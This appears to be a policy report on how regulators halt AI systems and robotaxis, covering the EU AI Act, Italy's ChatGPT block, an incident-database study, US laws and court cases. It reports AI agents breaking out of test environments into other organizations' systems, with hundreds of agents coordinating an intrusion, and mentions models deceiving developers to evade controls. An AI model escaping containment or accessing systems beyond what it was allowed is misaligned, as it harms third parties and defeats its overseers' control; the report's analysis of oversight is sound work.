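At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check whether users were children. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

The company could block the service only in Italy because a website can usually estimate a visitor's country from their internet address. Some Italians got around the block with software that disguises their location, and users in the rest of the world kept the service. Italy's order was therefore much closer to a suspension within one state than Commerce's order was.

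In April 2023 the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, four weeks after the block, and OpenAI got more time to introduce a system for verifying ages.

The Garante did not announce a fine until December 2024. OpenAI called the €15 million penalty disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome later annulled it. By then OpenAI had long since made the changes that the Garante had demanded in April 2023.

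OpenAI wanted to keep serving Italians, unlike Clearview AI, which ignored a fine from Italy's data protection authority. When a foreign company values the market, a halt order is much easier to enforce than a fine, because the company can't earn anything more there until it complies.

Speed also has a drawback, because a company that needs to get back online quickly may accept conditions that it could have defeated in court. OpenAI yielded within days, long before a court could examine the Garante's reasoning. The annulment of the fine does not establish, however, that the original order was wrong.

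### The EU's powers

The EU has since given its regulators powers specific to AI. The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office usually begins by requesting information. If the reply is insufficient, it can evaluate the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

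Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its AI model. Before the Commission does so, the AI Office can open a dialogue in which the company may offer binding commitments.

If a company refuses a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model, which gives it some leverage before any dispute over withdrawal.

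The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is much harsher, but the clause on it requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may withdraw a dangerous model without evaluating it first, but a court would probably expect strong evidence.

National market surveillance authorities have different powers. They supervise AI systems, which are the finished products built on models. These include high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

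| | National authorities | AI Office and Commission |
|---|---|---|
| What they supervise | Most AI systems, including high-risk ones | General-purpose models |
| Main ground for acting | The system presents a risk or breaks the rules | The developer breaks the rules, or the model presents a systemic risk |
| What they can require | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance, reduction of the risk, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
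| If the company refuses | The authority can ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself | The Commission can fine the developer |

If software for screening job applicants rejected people unfairly, a national authority in the EU could order that product off the market. The authority could not restrict the general-purpose model the product was built on, which might also power thousands of unrelated products. The authority must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for a system that breaks the rules. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so national authorities will have few of them to enforce before December 2027.

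The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez notes that no public authority has the power to press it. The people who oversee the system at the company using it are responsible for doing so. The company must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, but it may have to rely on the developer to learn about that risk.

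### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the EU's powers concerns incidents that occurred while AI models were being evaluated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during testing.

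Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During the intrusion, a regulator with every power in the AI Act would not have known which company to contact, whereas the police who stopped a Waymo car in San Bruno could at least see whose car it was.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both developers. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but described requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

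The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model that customers use but not a more dangerous one that its developer is still testing.

The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as well as of selling or using them. That duty would mean little if everything before a sale were exempt. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model already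 on sale in the EU than for one the developer has never released.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test that reaches other organizations' computers has become a real-world test. The developers could answer that the phrase means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that they had planned to keep these agents inside it.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to take a model off the market may not help much, because the developer could still run the model internally. For an accident during testing, the Commission would do better to demand stronger containment.

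As of 6 December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. It was still at the stage of requesting information, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's powers began only in August and no emergency was continuing, so the delay does not prove that those powers are weak. But the process has been much slower than the letter that ended all use of two models in one evening.

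### How often anyone stops an AI system

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often anyone interrupts a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He developed his categories on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and judged the hardest cases himself.

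After he excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or about 80 percent, he found that nothing had stopped the system. Private companies stopped 76 of the others, for example by withdrawing a product, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped 32.

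Perez then asked what had prevented a stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632 involved a legal or technical gap. He counted a gap as legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and as technical if somebody would have had to invent or build that technology.

| Type of harm | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Share that were legal |
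|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions, illustrates a legal gap. Critics had documented errors and racial bias in it, and anyone running it could have switched it off, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether to. The Tesla that drove under a truck in 2016 illustrates a technical gap. Its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and no regulator's order could have stopped the car in time.

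The study warns regulators against blaming every failure on a lack of legal power. A halt order can do little about a physical harm that takes two seconds. For such harms, regulators have to require better safeguards before the system starts, as California does with its safety case.

The 80 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The database collects reported failures, so a dangerous system that someone quietly switched off in time may never appear in it. A stop is also hard to distinguish from a late response. Perez counted Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal Tempe crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to park its security robots a few days after one hit a child, because he considered the harm already over.

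The findings about missing powers are even less reliable. The two language models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also made it a rule to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Someone who thought the main problem was that deepfakes are hard to detect would classify many of those cases as technical instead.

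The study is weakest on software agents. Perez found that autonomous systems usually lacked the technical means to stop, but that finding rests on 35 incidents. Of the 30 incidents with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The finding may therefore apply better to vehicles than to agents that write code or place orders.

Somebody or something nevertheless stopped 32 percent of the autonomous systems, compared with 18 percent of systems that had no autonomy. Perez does not establish why. One reason may be that many of the autonomous systems were vehicles, which often need a permit that an agency can suspend.

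### Laws that require a way to stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system or service: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. He excluded vehicle codes, so the tally leaves out the California DMV's powers.

Some of the seven are narrower than they sound. For example, California's Transparency Act requires developers to revoke a customer's license if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. This stops only that customer's use of the model, which keeps running for everyone else.

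Korea and Vietnam come closer to a true power to halt AI systems. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law does not settle which agency should act first. Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

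None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may return to service. Coordination matters because an agent's model and program usually run on different companies' servers. If the developer stops the model from responding, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.

Perez proposes requiring each of these companies to keep a working means of stopping its part. He would also let a regulator issue emergency orders to hosting and computing companies. Each order would have to give reasons, identify the activity to stop, expire unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming. These rules would have answered most of the procedural objections to the June order.

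The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026.

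Perez explains that the bill would require developers to be able to suspend a particular pattern of use as well as shut down a whole system, which would give the government the middle step it lacked in June. Developers would also have to preserve a model's weights and records when they stop it, so investigators could find out what went wrong. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez published his study in October.

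### State penalties and federal subpoenas

American states have concentrated on finding out about dangerous models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez observes that neither law lets that authority interrupt the model or explains what the authority should do with the report.

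The penalties are small for companies like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer had a one in four chance of getting caught hiding an incident, the expected penalty in California would be at most $250,000.

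California is not known to have fined anyone under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The revised RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The FTC has stronger means of getting information, including subpoenas, which compel recipients to provide documents or testimony. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

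These subpoenas do not restrict any model. To restrict one, the FTC would have to negotiate a consent order or win a case, probably by proving that a company had misled customers about its safeguards. Internal test results could be decisive evidence, and the company would have to produce them even if no model was causing harm at the time. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

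## Courts, politics and the cost of carrying out a threat

In the robotaxi game, revoking a permit cost the regulator $30 million, and the company ignored the threat of revocation because it knew about this cost. Carrying out a threat can be difficult for real agencies too, because courts can limit their penalties, other governments can overrule them, and the public may want the service back.

### Fines and the right to a jury

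The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases about money. Federal agencies nevertheless fined companies through their own judges for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, mainly because the penalty was meant to punish him. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could put more than 200 statutes in doubt.

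Telephone companies then used the ruling to challenge the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines survived because they are not binding. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case afresh to a jury. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the company in other proceedings.

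The FCC kept its procedure but lost much of its leverage. Suppose a company fined $57 million thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Justice Department will sue and, if it does, an 80 percent chance that it will win. If going to court would also cost the company $3 million in legal fees, its expected cost of refusing to pay is $29 million, about half the fine. AT&T and Verizon had paid before they sued, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Court declined to address their argument for a refund. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay, though some will still want to avoid a trial and the damage to their reputation.

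The ruling probably protects other agencies that must prove their case in court before they can collect, such as the Department of Energy. NHTSA is in a similar position because it has to go to court if a carmaker won't pay. The Federal Aviation Administration is more open to challenge because it can assess many drone fines itself, subject to a hearing before a Transportation Department judge. A drone company could argue that it never had the chance of a jury trial. The dispute doesn't affect state agencies such as the CPUC, since the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states.

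Permit decisions are even safer from legal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) describes the test as whether an agency's process displaces courts and juries in determining liability for monetary penalties. A suspension takes no money and is usually meant to stop a hazard. A company could argue that a suspension imposed purely as punishment should be treated like a fine, but a regulator that ties the suspension to a specific fault has a good answer.

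In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC could not make companies repay money under a section of law that allowed only injunctions, which order someone to do or stop doing something. The FTC had used that section to win a $1.27 billion order against the payday lender Scott Tucker, whose companies misled borrowers about what they would owe. The FTC can still seek refunds under another section, but it usually has to win an administrative case first and then persuade a court that the conduct was plainly dishonest.

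The FTC cannot fine a company for a first deception. If a company exaggerated its software agent's safeguards, the agency could ask a court to stop the claims fairly quickly. Taking the profits would be much slower, so the company still has a reason to make the claims until someone objects.

### Suspending first and hearing the company later

An emergency suspension takes away something valuable before the company has had a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a case about a New York harness racing trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug. The state had good reason to suspect him, so it could suspend his license immediately, but its law was defective because it did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. California's 21-day deadline for a hearing gives the DMV a good answer if a company makes the same complaint.

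If a suspension costs a robotaxi company $2 million a day, the company could lose $42 million in the three weeks before the hearing, even if it asks for one immediately. If it wins, it gets the permit back but probably not the money, because California's Government Code generally shields public agencies from damages for suspending or revoking a permit when the law leaves that decision to them.

That immunity makes the threat of suspension more credible because the DMV doesn't have to pay for mistaken suspensions. If it did, it might leave dangerous cars on the road until it was certain. But an innocent company bears the whole cost of a mistake, and the agency has less reason to check its facts. A faster hearing would reduce that cost without making the DMV hesitate to suspend.

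The rules are less settled for AI models. Perez points out that American law has not established what evidence justifies a halt, how a company can contest it, or who is responsible for a wrongful one. A mistaken halt could also hurt the developer's customers, who would have no part in the hearing.

### California, Arizona and Texas

A company that dislikes one state's rules can operate in another, as Uber did in 2016 when it moved its cars to Arizona. Texas later introduced an authorization law, enforceable since 28 May 2026, that resembles California's permit system but gives the regulator much less discretion.

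| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless service | Permit, test miles and a safety case | Written statement about the cars, and a plan for emergency services | Free authorization based on the company's own statements |
| Main ground for state action | Unreasonable risk to public safety | No permit based on a safety case to withdraw | Unsafe vehicles that have caused serious injury or are likely to |
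| Speed | Same day for an imminent hazard | Depends on the power used; Uber's suspension came eight days after a death | After notice and time to correct the problem |
| If the company contests it | An emergency order stays in force | Depends on the power used | The authorization returns if the state hearing is late |

An applicant for authorization in Texas acknowledges, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and reach a safe state if the driving system fails. The authorization never expires, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke it, but says it is unlikely to do so unless the driving could cause serious injury or death.

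Texas therefore has a power to restrict, the middle step of the enforcement pyramid, but can use it only when the threshold for revocation is met. Robotaxis that repeatedly blocked traffic might never meet that threshold. The police would still handle breaches of traffic law, and the Texas DMV invites the public to report serious safety concerns (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

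Waymo's cars driving into freeway work zones would probably meet the Texas standard, since a car at freeway speed could easily kill a worker. Even so, Texas DMV would have to notify the company and give it time to correct the problem before issuing a decision. The decision becomes final on the eleventh day if the company doesn't ask the department to review it. After a final decision, the company has ten days to request a hearing before a separate state office. The department then has ten days to file for the hearing, which must take place within 60 days of that filing.

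In Texas, a company gets its authorization back automatically if its hearing is late, so a backlog of hearings favors the company regardless of the condition of its cars. By contrast, the California DMV's stayed suspension of Tesla worked because inaction favored the regulator.

The rules are stricter about paperwork than about driving. The department may suspend or revoke an authorization immediately if the company fails to report a material change in its information within 30 days, according to a determination letter from the Texas Governor's office. This may be because a missing document is easy to prove, but the power to act immediately would be more useful against dangerous cars.

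Companies can tell more easily what would lose them their authorization in Texas than in California, where the rules never define "unreasonable risk". Texas also needs fewer experts because it collects signed statements instead of judging safety cases. However, it learns less before the cars arrive and has to wait longer once it finds a problem.

### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could remove some of California's powers through preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The main proposal for cars is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the Act would override state rules that wholly or partly prohibit driverless cars, provided the manufacturer has developed a safety case. The Act would also bar states from requiring reports that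 duplicate a federal crash database.

The limit on reporting could weaken enforcement even if the DMV kept its power to suspend, because the department relies on its own reports to decide when to escalate. A federal database would help only if it held the same details and state officials could see them quickly.

Supporters of the House bill object to a patchwork of state laws because a company sending trucks across the country would find one set of rules much easier to follow than fifty. An industry group representing Waymo has backed the bill despite resistance from unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). But the Eno Center for Transportation observes that robotaxi services have spread to several cities without a federal framework, so the patchwork has not stopped the industry from growing.

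The bill has little momentum. A House subcommittee advanced it on 10 February 2026 by only 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually. An earlier version passed the House unanimously in 2017, but its Senate counterpart failed, partly because senators, cities and safety groups objected to preemption.

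On 22 May 2026, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national standard requiring driverless trucks to be at least as safe as trucks with human drivers (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). It would also confirm that existing federal preemption on truck safety covers driverless trucks, which could put some of California's new truck rules in doubt.

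Congress has until 11 December 2026 to renew federal transport programs, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11* (South Valley Ledger, 2026) reports that on 19 November supporters were still urging Congress to pass the BUILD America 250 Act. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

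The Trump administration is also working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Aued (2026) writes in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states are filling the void until those requirements are finished. States also face pressure over the move to driverless trucks, which has met public wariness and even litigation, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

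State AI laws face a similar threat. In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a five-year pause on these laws from a budget bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a company that expects the Justice Department to challenge a law has a reason to delay complying with it. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

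### San Francisco's requests

San Francisco has had more trouble with robotaxis than almost any other city, but the state decides whether they can operate. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services there without restriction. The city asked the commission to reconsider and put the decision on hold in the meantime. The commission had not acted on either request by 24 October, when the DMV suspended Cruise, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

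The city had complained that robotaxis blocked traffic and interfered with firefighters, and wanted the service to expand in steps as it met safety targets. This would have given the CPUC an option between refusing permission and granting it in full. Cities see such problems first, but they also have reasons to favor local drivers or transit agencies. A state might therefore reasonably keep the final decision while promising to answer a city's request within a fixed time.

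In July 2026 San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin to control driverless cars, especially around emergency crews. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, calls this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy. Some residents had begun to sour on the service after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and car malfunctions during a power outage. Restricting a popular company can evidently become less politically risky within one mayor's term.

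### When a ban could cause more injuries

Banning robotaxis does more harm if they crash less than human drivers. Waymo itself calculated that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes, but it has published much of its method. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and other Waymo employees compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the areas it served. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

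The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo checked this by counting liability claims instead. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) reports that Waymo had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Waymo still had about 90 percent fewer claims than people driving recent cars, so newer safety equipment does not explain the gap.

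Suppose robotaxis in one region drive 2 million miles a week, and human drivers there have four injury-causing crashes per million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have eight such crashes, and robotaxis with 82 percent fewer would have about 1.4. If human drivers took over every trip, a full suspension would add about 6.6 crashes a week. It would reduce injuries only if the fault that prompted it would otherwise have caused more crashes than that.

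That calculation is a reason to prefer narrow restrictions to full suspensions. If freeways accounted for 5 percent of the miles and carried the same risk as other roads, barring robotaxis only from freeways, as the DMV did with Waymo, would add about one crash every three weeks.

Conservative columnist Timothy Carney argues in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is an industry that profits when people get hurt. Lawyers do have a financial interest in crashes, but their motives don't determine whether a particular restriction is sensible.

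Critics can accept the crash figures and still support a suspension over a specific fault, as in Cruise's case. The figures also don't show that Waymo is safer on freeways, because Kusano and colleagues studied ordinary streets. Road workers and others put at risk may gain little from a passenger's safer trip. And some robotaxi riders would otherwise walk or take a bus instead of travelling by car.

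Regulators should count the injuries a ban might cause, but should not let a good average safety record excuse a known, serious fault. Much of the safety evidence still comes from Waymo or from work done with it, so a company whose data are better than its rivals' has a reason to let outsiders check them.

### Staff, skills and the company's data

Agencies are small compared with the fleets they supervise. The Washington Post reported that NHTSA lost about 4 percent of its staff to job cuts in February 2025, including some of the few people who worked on automated driving. An agency that must rely on the Justice Department to collect its fines also competes with other agencies for Justice Department lawyers' time.

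Hiring more inspectors would help less than it seems. Waymo provides about 500,000 trips a week. Spending ten minutes on one trip in every thousand would take inspectors 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. But if the cars made a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100,000, they would make five a week, and the inspectors would see one about every four years. Inspectors need the company's own alerts to know which trips to look at.

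A company's first account of an incident can be badly incomplete even when it comes forward. Perez recounts that when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its software had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the early account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal. Reports published in August, one of them by outside researchers, described about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A regulator relying on the July account might have ordered a fix for one agent when the larger problem was how the agents worked together.

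Software agents also change after a company has tested them. Reed and colleagues describe how an agent's behavior can drift as it interacts with people and other systems, and argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective. The developer and its customer each know only some of the risks, so a regulator would need continuing access to both companies' records, but few agencies have the staff to read them.

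Better information makes a regulator's threats more credible without new sanctions. A regulator that receives raw logs immediately after a serious incident and can pay independent experts to examine them has less reason to fear acting on a mistake.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Companies may also doubt that a sanction is about safety. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

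Courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

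The government has a reasonable argument that a military cannot depend on software whose supplier might limit its use during a war. But it could have met much of that concern by buying from another supplier. A designation goes further because it marks the company as a danger, and the timing made it easy for Anthropic to portray the measure as punishment for its position.

The two main federal actions against Anthropic in 2026 also create conflicting incentives. In June, the Commerce Department's order worked within hours because the company could switch off its models remotely. In September, the appeals court accepted that the company's influence over its models was itself a risk. A developer that wants to satisfy safety regulators and also sell to the military may no longer know whether to keep that control.

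Responsive regulation depends on companies believing that compliance will bring relief from sanctions. A company that thinks it was sanctioned for disagreeing with the government has a reason to stay quiet in public but little reason to make its systems safer. An agency can reduce that suspicion by identifying the hazard, publishing its evidence and stating what would end the sanction. The DMV's freeway order identified a hazard that anyone could see on video, which makes it much harder for Waymo to call the order retaliation.
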